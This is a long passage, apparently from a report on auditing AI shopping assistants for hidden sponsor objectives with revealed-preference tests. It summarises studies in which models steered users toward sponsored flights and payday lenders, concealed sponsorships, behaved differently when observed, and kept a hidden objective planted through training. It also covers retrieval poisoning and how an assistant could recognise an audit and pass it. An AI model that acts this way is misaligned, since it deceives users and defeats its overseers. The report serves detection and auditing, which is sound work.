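An auditor who runs many tests will find some departures that look significant by chance. Ten laptops form 45 pairs. If the auditor tests each pair separately at the 5% level, an honest assistant will produce about two false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one is 90% if the tests are independent. Testing each pair at the 5% level divided by 45 keeps the overall probability of a false alarm at or below 5%, but it roughly doubles the data needed. The comparison on {A, C} would need about 118 choices from each side instead of 55.

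The same problem arises when the auditor looks for the beneficiary after seeing the results. With 20 manufacturers, the chance that at least one appears favored at the 5% level is 64%, again if the tests are independent. It is safer to name the suspected sponsor in advance and combine all the menus into one test of whether the recommendations favor it. If there is no suspect, the auditor can use half the data to find one and the other half to run the test.

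Small tilts remain hard to detect. By the same calculation, detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 3,100 choices, compared with 150 for a rise from 5% to 10%. For an assistant that makes a million recommendations a month, that one-point rise means 10,000 more departures from what users wanted.

Rare steering is even harder to detect. If an assistant steers just enough users to raise its departure rate from 2% to 2.1%, an auditor who samples ordinary questions needs about 123,000 of them. Selective sampling can greatly reduce this number, but only if the auditor can guess when the steering happens, for instance in conversations with users who seem wealthy.

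## How consistent language models' choices have proved to be

An auditor needs to know how consistent models are without a sponsor before trying to recognize a sponsor's influence. In 2023 Yiting Chen and three co-authors gave GPT-3.5 budget tests like those economists give people. The model divided money between two goods in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. Andrews reports that its average consistency score (CCEI) was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than human subjects had scored in comparable experiments.

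Very simple rules could do well on those tests. As Andrews points out, the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets. A chooser that always spent half its money on each good, whatever the prices, would have scored a perfect 1.

### Moral choices from long menus

Models have done much worse on harder menus. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) gave 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm. Answers ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In each of 160 rounds, a model chose one of 100 sets of five answers. A budget linked the answers, so moving one further along its scale meant moving others back. Seror could therefore test the choices for GARP as if the answers were goods.

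No model satisfied GARP. Seror compared each model's CCEI with the scores of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95% of the random choosers. Chance alone would produce about two such models, so some of the consistency was probably real, but most models were hard to distinguish from random choice. The lowest CCEI among the seven was only 0.333.

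Some of these failures are weak evidence about moral preferences. Several models picked "Option 1" in every round, and one added a note that its selection was random. The menus may also have forced some violations, because their 100 options didn't always include the answers a consistent model would have chosen. Seror collected the data in October 2024, and newer models may do better. Still, the gap between these scores and GPT-3.5's suggests that an auditor can't assume a consistency score from one kind of choice holds for another.

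### Scoring models without correct answers

Andrews proposes making such tests a routine part of evaluating models. A program can generate thousands of choice problems and check the answers against one another, so nobody has to decide which answers are right. Andrews would also describe each problem in several ways and count contradictory answers as violations.

The proposal covers beliefs as well as choices. Suppose a model gives a laptop a 60% chance of lasting five years and a 50% chance of not lasting that long. A trader could sell the model two claims, one for 30 cents that pays 50 cents if the laptop lasts, and one for 25 cents that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. The trader collects 55 cents and pays out 50 either way. Andrews's penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which here is 5 cents. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the penalty is zero exactly when some probability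 distribution fits all the model's answers.

A third test checks beliefs and preferences together and can detect inconsistencies that GARP misses. Suppose a model buys two kinds of claims, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it stays dry.

| Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Money spent | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
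| 1 | 1 | 90 | 40 | 50 |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second bundle would have cost 130 at the first prices, far more than the model had. But if extra money matters less the more one has, buying more rain claims than dry claims at twice the price makes sense only for someone who thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second purchase makes sense only for someone who thinks rain is no more likely than dry weather, so no single belief fits both purchases. An assistant could fail in the same way if its estimate of a product's reliability changed during a sponsor's campaign. Andrews found no published results from this test on language models.

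A fixed bias in beliefs would incur none of these penalties, just as a fixed commission causes no GARP violations. An assistant that always estimated a competitor's chance of lasting at 65% and of failing at 35% would incur no penalty, even if the true chance of lasting were 80%.

Developers could also use the penalties in training. In the closest existing work, *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained a model to predict other people's choices. They took a general-purpose time-series forecasting model and trained it further on artificial data that satisfied GARP. According to Andrews, its predictions of consumers' choices improved substantially.

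### Reading preferences from a model's internal scores

For some models, researchers can get choice probabilities from the model's own scores instead of repeating a question thousands of times. Before a model produces each piece of text, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every candidate. A candidate's probability is proportional to e^(logit/temperature). Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is the multinomial logit model, and therefore the Luce rule. A model thus follows the Luce rule by construction within a single prompt, but experiments are needed to find out whether its scores stay the same when the menu changes.

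Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models menus of investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. For the seven open-weight models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect, they read the logits directly. For the other five, they mostly had to estimate probabilities from repeated answers.

All the models almost always preferred a clearly better investment, one with a higher return and lower risk. They did much worse when the researchers changed something that should not have mattered. The table shows scores for eight of the models, with 1 as a perfect score in each column.

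| Model | Treats two identical investments alike | Avoids cycles | Keeps the same odds when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
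| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |

The last column measures independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the property that Suleymanov's model uses to detect a second objective. If adding an option changes the odds between the other two by a factor of f, the score is 2/(1 + f). In Suleymanov's example, an assistant that serves its user half the time changes the odds between laptops A and B from 1:1 to 7:8 when C is removed. That is a factor of 8/7, which gives a score of 0.933. All 12 models scored below 0.933 on average, although none had a sponsor and no sensible investor would choose the added option.

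An auditor who treated violations of IIA as evidence of a second objective would therefore have suspected all of these models. Sampling error can't explain the violations, at least in the open-weight models, because their logits are exact. Models may violate IIA less when they reason before answering. Buchanan and Foster limit their main claims to immediate, one-letter choices between investments.

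They suggest that the violations are linked to sensitivity to position, since some models with severe position bias also had very low IIA scores. But the link looks weak across all the models, with a correlation of only about 0.25 between the two scores. Gemma 2, for example, treated identical investments fairly evenly (0.797) but scored 0.327 on IIA.

Position bias is easier to remove. Suppose investment A would lead investment B by d on the logit scale without the bias, and whichever comes first gains b. A leads by d + b when it comes first, and B leads by b − d when the order is swapped. Half the difference between these leads is d. Buchanan and Foster corrected most of their measurements this way.

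The corrected choices fitted a simple formula for attitudes to risk fairly well, especially in the open-weight models. Every model was risk-averse, but the degree varied by a factor of almost four. On these estimates, GPT-4o would prefer an investment with a 5% expected return and a standard deviation of 10% to one with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 35%, while GPT-4o mini would prefer the second. A customer could therefore get opposite recommendations from two models from the same company, each following a fairly stable preference that she hadn't chosen.

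Developers can also train a model to have a preference they choose. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two levels of risk aversion, then estimated the level from its choices on menus it had not seen in training. The estimated risk-aversion parameter was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Both trained versions treated identical investments almost perfectly evenly, scoring about 0.99, compared with 0.836 before training. The IIA score rose to 0.948 for the first target but fell to 0.800 for the second. Buchanan and Foster present this as a way for users to get a model that shares their preferences. A company could use the same method to give a model a sponsor's preferences, and might also make the model's choices more consistent.

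### Models that had to do the task they chose

Most preference tests only ask a model which of two things it would choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers carry out their choices. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, a model chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. In a second experiment, it chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200 in the style of the website Quora. In the third, it chose between two work assignments from different industries and began the one it had picked. The researchers cut off this work after 300 tokens, roughly 200 words, but had not told the models about the limit before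 they chose.

The researchers measured coherence by counting how often choices among three options formed a cycle. More capable models produced fewer cycles. On the Quora-style questions, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its rate of cycles was −0.67. More capable models also chose the same kinds of option more decisively.

Some of the cycles came from the order of the options. A model that always picks whichever option comes first will choose A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A". If the order is random, such a model will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, as often as a model choosing at random. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's position bias separately. The table converts some of their estimates into odds for two otherwise equally attractive options.

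| Model | Quora-style questions | Work assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 to 1 for the first | 257 to 1 for the first |
| Mistral Large | 4 to 1 for the second | 62 to 1 for the first |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 to 1 for the second | 40 to 1 for the second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 to 1 for the second | 3 to 1 for the first |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 to 1 for the second | 1.2 to 1 for the first |
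| GPT 5.4 | 1.4 to 1 for the second | 1.6 to 1 for the second |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4 to 1 for the second | 1.1 to 1 for the first |

Models that reasoned before answering generally had much smaller position biases. For several models, the direction of the bias depended on the task, so an auditor can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere.

The trend toward coherence is less certain without the most biased models. When Wang and colleagues excluded those with odds above about 3 to 1, the correlation on the Quora-style questions weakened to −0.60, and the correlation between the models' ranks was no longer statistically significant. On the work assignments, the correlation was −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer the results for all 20 models, since a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. But an auditor has reason to prefer the filtered results, because randomizing the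 order stops position bias from consistently favoring a sponsor.

Other evidence on the trend is mixed. Wang and colleagues say their result confirms a 2025 study by Mazeika and co-authors, which found that larger models stated more coherent preferences. Andrews cites later stress tests that still found substantial incoherence, and considers the strength of the trend contested.

Models often had preferences that a user would not have asked for. They tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was not, even at the same output length, and this difference was larger in more capable models. All 20 models tended to avoid requests for product or service recommendations. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other features being equal, these questions had about one sixth the odds of being chosen.

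Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. The preferences may still be side effects of training, and the experiments can't settle this because the researchers had no access to the models before their final training. The researchers also relied on language models to label the questions, and those models often disagreed about the labels. But if an assistant's reluctance to give bad news carried over into its recommendations, it would be a stable goal that neither the user nor a sponsor had chosen, and a coherence test would not flag it.

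### Changes of wording and context

A model can be consistent within one set of questions and still choose differently when the same issue comes up in another form. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about 23 general principles, using ten paraphrases of each question. They then placed each principle in concrete situations and measured how much the share of answers favoring it changed. The average change was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on most of the general questions.

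These figures overstate how inconsistent the models were. In one case, GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable. It then said that a car should swerve to hit one person instead of five, but not to hit two instead of five. A single ranking of outcomes could produce both choices, because they involve different numbers of deaths. In another case, the general question asked what people look for in a partner, while the concrete one asked the model to choose as a particular person. Wang and colleagues add that the concrete situations were still hypothetical, so the model never had to act on its choice.

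In the comparison most useful to an auditor, the researchers changed little except the sex of the people involved. When the model played Peter, it chose a very attractive partner over one with a higher income, but when it played Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the partner with the higher income. Asked to explain, the model wrote that Kate would value compatibility and stability, and didn't mention sex. That explanation would have misled the researchers, but they could identify sex as the cause because they had varied it, which is also how the sponsor-swap test works.

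### Whether a measured preference affects other behavior

Even a coherent set of choices may not reveal a goal that a model pursues elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026). They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and found that all seven had coherent preferences. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations as competition entries. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

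The models did not write better when the prize was an outcome they had ranked higher, even if that outcome was saving 1,000 lives. Their writing did improve when the instructions told them to try harder, and it got worse when the prize was something harmful, such as research on biological weapons. That decline makes it less likely that the models ignored the prize, though they may not have treated it as real.

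For an auditor, then, asking an assistant which company it would rather see make money is a poor substitute for testing its recommendations. An assistant might state a clear preference that never affects what it recommends. It might also show no preference when asked and still favor one company's laptops, for example because of the reviews in its training data.

### What more coherent models mean for the tests

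If models become more coherent, coherence tests will produce fewer false alarms, but passing one may also be weaker evidence that an assistant is loyal. Suppose one assistant in ten is sponsored. Some sponsored assistants switch between the user's interests and the sponsor's, and always fail the test. The rest blend the two in fixed proportions, and fail only through ordinary errors, as often as loyal assistants do.

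| | Loyal assistants that fail | Chance that an assistant is sponsored if it fails | Chance that it is sponsored if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-prone models, half of sponsored ones switch | 40% | 16% | 5% |
| Coherent models, half of sponsored ones switch | 2% | 74% | 5% |
| Coherent models, a tenth of sponsored ones switch | 2% | 40% | 9% |

Fewer errors make a failure much more informative, as the second row shows, but do not change how informative a pass is. A pass becomes less informative only if sponsored assistants also serve the sponsor more consistently. In the last row, an assistant that passes has a 9% chance of being sponsored, barely below the auditor's initial estimate of 10%.

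The last row is probably the most realistic for future assistants. Buchanan and Foster's training method gives a model a single fixed utility function, which need not be the user's. This favors the second view, that an auditor has to compare recommendations with what the user wants. For now, failures of IIA still aren't good evidence of a sponsor, because models without sponsors fail so often.

### Choices in a test and choices in use

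All these results come from tests, and an assistant may choose differently with real customers. Buchanan and Foster's models answered with one letter, while a shopping assistant may reason at length, and Andrews cites evidence that more reasoning makes models' choices more consistent. Andrews also describes a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. An auditor should therefore test the assistant with the instructions the company gives it.

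More worryingly, an assistant might behave better when researchers are watching. If so, Suleymanov's comparison of laboratory and field compliance would show a gap between the two estimates.

Since order and wording can affect a model's choices, the laboratory and field estimates could differ because the laboratory listed the products in a different order or described them differently. Both estimates also assume that the Luce rule holds across menus, which Buchanan and Foster's results call into question. One safeguard is to repeat the laboratory estimate with several orders and wordings. If those changes alone move it by ten percentage points, a ten-point gap between laboratory and field is not evidence of different behavior.

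Current models can often detect when they are being tested. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced their results, but consider it less of a threat than in most evaluations, because the models had to do the work they chose and it was far from obvious which choice the researchers would consider right. An audit for hidden commissions lacks the second protection, because the right answer is easy to guess if the instructions mention a commission and the user has clearly stated what she wants.

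An assistant that recognizes the audit could serve the user in both versions of a sponsor-swap test, then favor the sponsor again once the test ends. It would have a harder time producing a false alarm, because each version runs in a separate conversation and the assistant can't see what changed between them. Recognition therefore casts more doubt on a pass than on a finding that recommendations follow the commission. To make recognition less likely, an auditor can copy the wording of real customers' questions and put the commission where the company's own instructions would put it.

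## Experiments in which the second objective was known

The most reliable way to judge a detection method is to try it on an assistant whose second objective the experimenters planted. No published study appears to have done this with a full set of revealed preference tests. But other experiments have given assistants a sponsor to favor, and their results show what steering looks like in practice. The judgments below about which test would have caught the steering are this report's own, inferred from the published designs and figures.

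### A customer who wanted an electric car

*Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) reports an early experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told to act in a customer's best interests and also to represent Shell. The prompt described the model as a believer in fossil fuels who was committed to maximizing Shell's profits and skeptical about climate change. The customer had $50,000 and much preferred an electric car, but was open to other cars. The store offered a Tesla Model 3 for $40,000 and a Porsche Cayenne for $50,000.

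GPT-4 bought the Porsche in 233 of 240 trials. GPT-3.5 bought it in 80 of 117 trials when Shell would see its explanation, but in only 2 of 92 when Shell would not.

A coherence test would have had little chance of catching GPT-4, which faced one menu and nearly always made the same choice. The user-preference test needed only one purchase, because the customer had said which kind of car she preferred. No fixed ranking of the two cars explains GPT-3.5's choices, but an auditor would have discovered this only by varying who read the explanation. A sponsor-swap test would have replaced Shell with a company that profits from electric cars. It would also have had to remove the opinions about fossil fuels, since those alone could favor the Porsche.

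In a second version, the company was OpenAI, and the customer wanted to rent a Nazi propaganda film, with a romantic comedy as second choice. Both models picked the comedy every time. (Phelps and Ranson report 480 trials, although the counts in their table add up to 472.) All of these choices fail the user-preference test. But the models might well have refused the propaganda film without any mention of OpenAI, since their training discourages such content, so the failures don't show that naming the company caused the models to choose the comedy.

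### Sponsored flights

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and experiments with sponsors soon followed. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged the model to favor certain airlines but did not require it to. The model then received two flight options, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much as the other. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

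Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book an unsponsored flight, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and whether it disclosed the sponsorship. The table shows five of the models, none of which is now its developer's latest.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Concealed the sponsorship when it brought up a sponsored alternative |
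|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude steered users least, but it was also the least likely to tell them about the sponsor. Grok was the most likely to tell them, so an auditor who treated disclosure as a sign of loyalty would have ranked Grok first and Claude last.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5 9B. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended it 61% of the time and GPT-4o 45%.

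### Commission and wealth

Both groups also varied the commission rate and the user's wealth. Maier and colleagues ran 100 trials of each combination with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

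The size of the commission had almost no effect on the model's recommendations, while the user's wealth had a very large effect. A test that varied only the commission would have found no sign of a hidden objective in this model.

An assistant with no sponsor might also suggest expensive flights to wealthy people, on the theory that they care less about price. The random choice of airlines doesn't rule out this explanation, because the sponsored flight was always the more expensive one. A full sponsor-swap test would put the sponsorship on the cheaper flight in half the trials.

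Another experiment by Maier and colleagues gives better evidence that the sponsorship mattered. They added a line to the user's message that told the assistant to disregard any instruction to favor sponsored airlines and didn't mention price. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 61% to zero and GPT-4o's from 45% to 3%. The line may have turned the models against sponsored airlines instead of making them neutral, so it is only a rough substitute for removing the sponsor. If removing the sponsor had the same effect on GPT-4o, about 15 answers with the sponsor and 15 without would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power.

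Could the recommendations alone have exposed the sponsor? Wu and colleagues fitted them with a formula in which the log of the odds of recommending the sponsored flight equals

a + b × (price of the other flight − price of the sponsored flight) / user's wealth + c × commission rate × price of the sponsored flight.

Here a is a general leaning toward the sponsored flight, b is the weight on the user's interest and c is the weight on the company's. For any one user, the formula gives each flight a fixed score and chooses by the Luce rule. It is the blend of two objectives that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) however much weight the sponsor gets. If the same scores also determined choices from longer menus, neither a test of IIA nor a search for two separate objectives would detect the second objective. The experiments offered only two flights at a time, so they can't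 show whether the scores would stay fixed in longer menus.

The user-preference test would have done much better, as long as the auditor could assume that users want the cheaper of two similar flights. Suppose a loyal assistant recommends the expensive flight 5% of the time. An auditor could collect 15 recommendations and reject any assistant that picked the expensive flight three times or more. This test would have a 4% chance of rejecting a loyal assistant and an 84% chance of catching one that steered as often as Claude 4.5 Opus.

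### When users say exactly what they want

That calculation assumes the auditor knows a preference the user hasn't mentioned. The result changes completely when the user states it. Maier and colleagues tried four additions to the user's message, including the one about ignoring sponsorship.

| Addition to the user's message | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
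|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Maier and colleagues emphasize the comparison table, but the last addition also includes an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. The experiment doesn't show how much the table would help without that instruction. Most of the benefit may come from the instruction, since for the open-weight models it worked nearly as well without a table.

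This helps users but makes the second objective harder for auditors to detect. An earlier section recommended starting with invented users who state all their preferences, because the assistant then makes fewer mistakes unrelated to a hidden objective. Most of the models here would have passed that audit. Qwen3.5 9B recommended the sponsored flight in 81% of ordinary requests but in only 1% of requests for the cheapest flight, a departure rate that looks like random error.

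The steering happened when the user's request left the assistant some discretion, so an auditor needs to test vague requests as well as precise ones. The user-preference test can detect little on a vague request, because almost any recommendation is compatible with it. The sponsor-swap test still works, because it compares two answers to the same request.

Instructions from the company were less reliable than instructions from the user. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time when the site's prompt told it to consider only the customer's interest. In the original study, the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often exceeded 90% with the same instruction. A company's written promise to put users first is therefore poor evidence of how its assistant behaves, even if the model receives that promise word for word.

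### Deciding what the assistant recommended

Revealed preference tests start from a list of choices, but a chatbot replies in paragraphs, so both groups used another language model as a judge to decide which flight each reply recommended. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges. GPT-4o classified 47% of them as recommending the sponsored flight, an open-weight model from OpenAI 65%, and GPT-4o mini 71%.

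Simple programming errors had even larger effects. In the first attempt at the replication, one judge used up its word limit on reasoning before it could answer, and the measured rate was 4.7%. An auditor who relied on that result would have concluded that nearly all the models were loyal.

A sponsor-swap test is less vulnerable to a bad judge if the judge makes the same mistakes in both versions. The auditor can help ensure this by hiding the sponsor's name from the judge. Phelps and Ranson avoided the problem by making the model enter a product number, although a model may behave differently when filling in a form than when chatting.

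### Steering that leaves the choice alone

An assistant can also serve a sponsor without changing its final recommendation. In the experiment where users had already chosen a flight, GPT-5.1 mentioned the sponsored alternative in more than 80% of cases. If the user declined and the assistant booked the original flight, the booking record would show only that it followed the user's request. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights. But Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favorably than the requested one about 96% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

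*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured such language in detail for sponsored books. When the instructions told models to persuade, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. They also wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book and were more likely to attach warnings to its competitors. When the models had only to place the sponsored books, these differences almost vanished. An auditor would then learn little from the descriptions and would have to look at which books the assistant chose to show. The tests in this report use only those choices.

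In another experiment, a user in financial trouble asked for advice. The prompt encouraged the assistant to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit." Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned them in at most 1% of replies, while all the other models that Wu and colleagues tested did so in at least 60%. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o named a payday lender or loan in all 200 trials.

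A test that offers only a choice of lenders would not reveal this harm, because every option is bad. The auditor has to include "no loan" among the options and know that the user would be better off with it. Switching the sponsor from one lender to another could also miss the problem. If the assistant promoted whichever lender was paying, the auditor might treat the change as a minor bias between similar products. Comparing the assistant's recommendations when a lender is paying with those when there is no sponsor would reveal more.

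### Shops that sell the best position

In the experiments described so far, researchers told the assistant whom to favor. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied shopping agents that had no such instructions and ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They built a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomized each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, then asked the agent to buy something suitable for a typical person.

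All three models responded to price and ratings in the expected direction, and all three were less likely to buy a product labeled "Sponsored." They also preferred the top row, a placement that sponsors often buy. The table starts with a product in the bottom row with a 10% chance of selection. The first row of results comes from Allouah and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from their estimates in the same way.

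| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Move it to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Do both | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

For two of the models, a sponsor that bought a place in the top row would at least roughly double its sales, despite the label. The shop's objective would affect what the agent buys through the agent's preference for the top of the page, even if the agent had no hidden objective and didn't know who was paying.

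This complicates the earlier advice to randomize product order. Randomizing keeps position bias from being mistaken for a hidden objective, but here it would also remove the sponsor's influence from the data. An auditor of the whole shop has to keep its real layout and swap everything the sponsor pays for, including position. An auditor testing only the agent should randomize, and the two can correctly reach opposite conclusions.

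Coherence tests wouldn't help much in detecting the agents' position preferences. Allouah and colleagues describe the agents' choices with a conditional logit model, in which each product's score depends on its own features and position. If that model is right and the positions stay fixed, the choices satisfy IIA. The position effect persisted when the agents were asked to ignore position and when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its preference from the bottom row to the top, so an audit of one version may be a poor guide to the next.

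The study also measured ordinary error on near-ties, which earlier sections recommended for detecting small biases. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest in about 9% of trials. When one product was rated 0.1 higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 15% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 29%. Larger differences reduced the errors. These agents had no sponsor, so an auditor who relied on near-ties without a control would have wrongly concluded that they had a hidden objective.

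*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar system, ABxLab, which varies prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic web shop. These changes shifted agents' decisions predictably and substantially. Experimenters could use ABxLab for a sponsor-swap test if they also varied what the agent knew about who was paying.

### Steady favorites without a sponsor

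A model can consistently favor a brand even when nobody has paid for it. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 for recommendations in March 2025. They wrote 207 questions on each of ten topics, from the perspective of nine types of user, such as the budget-conscious and the environmentally minded, and repeated each topic five times.

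The models' brand recommendations were very stable. GPT-4o put Dell among its first five laptop recommendations in 85% of answers, and DeepSeek did so in 82%. Laptop brand rankings had a correlation above 0.95 between repetitions. GPT-4o named American running-shoe brands about four times as often as European ones, although the ten best-selling brands include four American and three European companies.

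If Dell had been a sponsor, an auditor could easily have mistaken this for Dell's influence, because the recommendations consistently favored one company and changed little between types of user. A user-preference test might have shown that the recommendations didn't suit some users, but it would not have shown why.

Stability makes it easier for a sponsor-swap test to detect a change. An auditor who asked all 207 laptop questions with and without a commission for a competitor could detect a fall of about 11 percentage points from Dell's 85%. The audit could still miss a preference for Dell that came from training.

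A model that favors its own developer raises a stronger commercial suspicion. *The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which coding agents chose which company's AI to build into a program. Claude used Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's essentially all the time, though neither had instructions to do so. The comparison resembles a sponsor-swap, since the favored product changes with the company that benefits. But the agents also differ in their training, and each may choose its own developer's software because it knows that software better.

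The experimenters then told each agent that the other company's product was better. Codex mostly switched, while Claude kept choosing Anthropic's product about as often as before. The agents' choices alone couldn't show whether they were mistaken about which product was better or were serving their developers. Codex behaved as if it had been mistaken. Claude's behavior doesn't fit that explanation unless it disbelieved what it was told. Claude could still have reasoned that it would make fewer errors with familiar software, so the result narrows the possibilities without proving that it was serving Anthropic.

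Even without brand favorites, an assistant may often misjudge what a particular user needs. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) asked GPT-5 to choose the best of five options for a user, one of which was the benchmark's reference answer for that user. GPT-5 chose the reference answer for 54% of laptop requests, 59% of car requests and 97% of software requests. If every other choice counts as a departure, the error rate for laptops is 46% even without a sponsor.

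That rate makes small amounts of steering much harder to find. Detecting a rise from 46% to 51% takes about 615 choices, compared with about 150 for a rise from 5% to 10%. An auditor can reduce the problem by using simple preferences, such as for the cheaper of two otherwise identical laptops, but the steering in the flight experiments was weakest when the preferences were simple.

### Objectives hidden outside the instructions

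A sponsor can influence an assistant's advice through the documents the assistant retrieves as well as through its instructions. *The Illusion of Choice* tested a system that looked up documents before giving advice. The researchers planted misleading documents among its sources and told it to present the evidence strategically. They knew the correct answers because they had built the decision problems. The manipulation reduced decision accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for AI agents acting on people's behalf.

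Comparing the decisions with the correct answers exposes losses this large almost immediately, but identifying the cause is harder. An agent that reads a false document can make a bad recommendation even when its objective is to help the user, so its choices may still be coherent. A sponsor-swap that changed only the instructions would leave the false documents in place, so the auditor would have to suspect the documents and swap them too.

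Training can make an objective even harder to detect. In 2025 Anthropic ran an audit of a model it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and observe its behavior, did not.

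One unsuccessful team is too little evidence to show that behavior can never reveal such an objective. The comparison also varied access to the training data and the internals together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. But the result fits the third view. The model had picked up odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. A user-preference test that included a recipe request could show that the user hadn't wanted chocolate, but nothing in the recipe would point to reward models. A sponsor-swap test wouldn't have helped either, because no company profited from the chocolate and the auditor would have had no sponsor to swap.

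### The experiment that is missing

Each of these studies has part of what a full test needs. The flight experiments introduced a sponsor as the second objective but offered only two options at a time, too few to test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The mock store randomized almost everything on the page but gave the agent no second objective. Combining the two designs would be straightforward.

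An experiment with three flights could use four menus, one with all three flights and one for each pair. Each menu would appear with four versions of the instructions, which name one of the three airlines as the sponsor or name no sponsor. The user would either state a full ranking or make a vague request. That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. With 100 answers per combination, each from a new conversation with the flights in random order, the experiment would need 3,200 answers.

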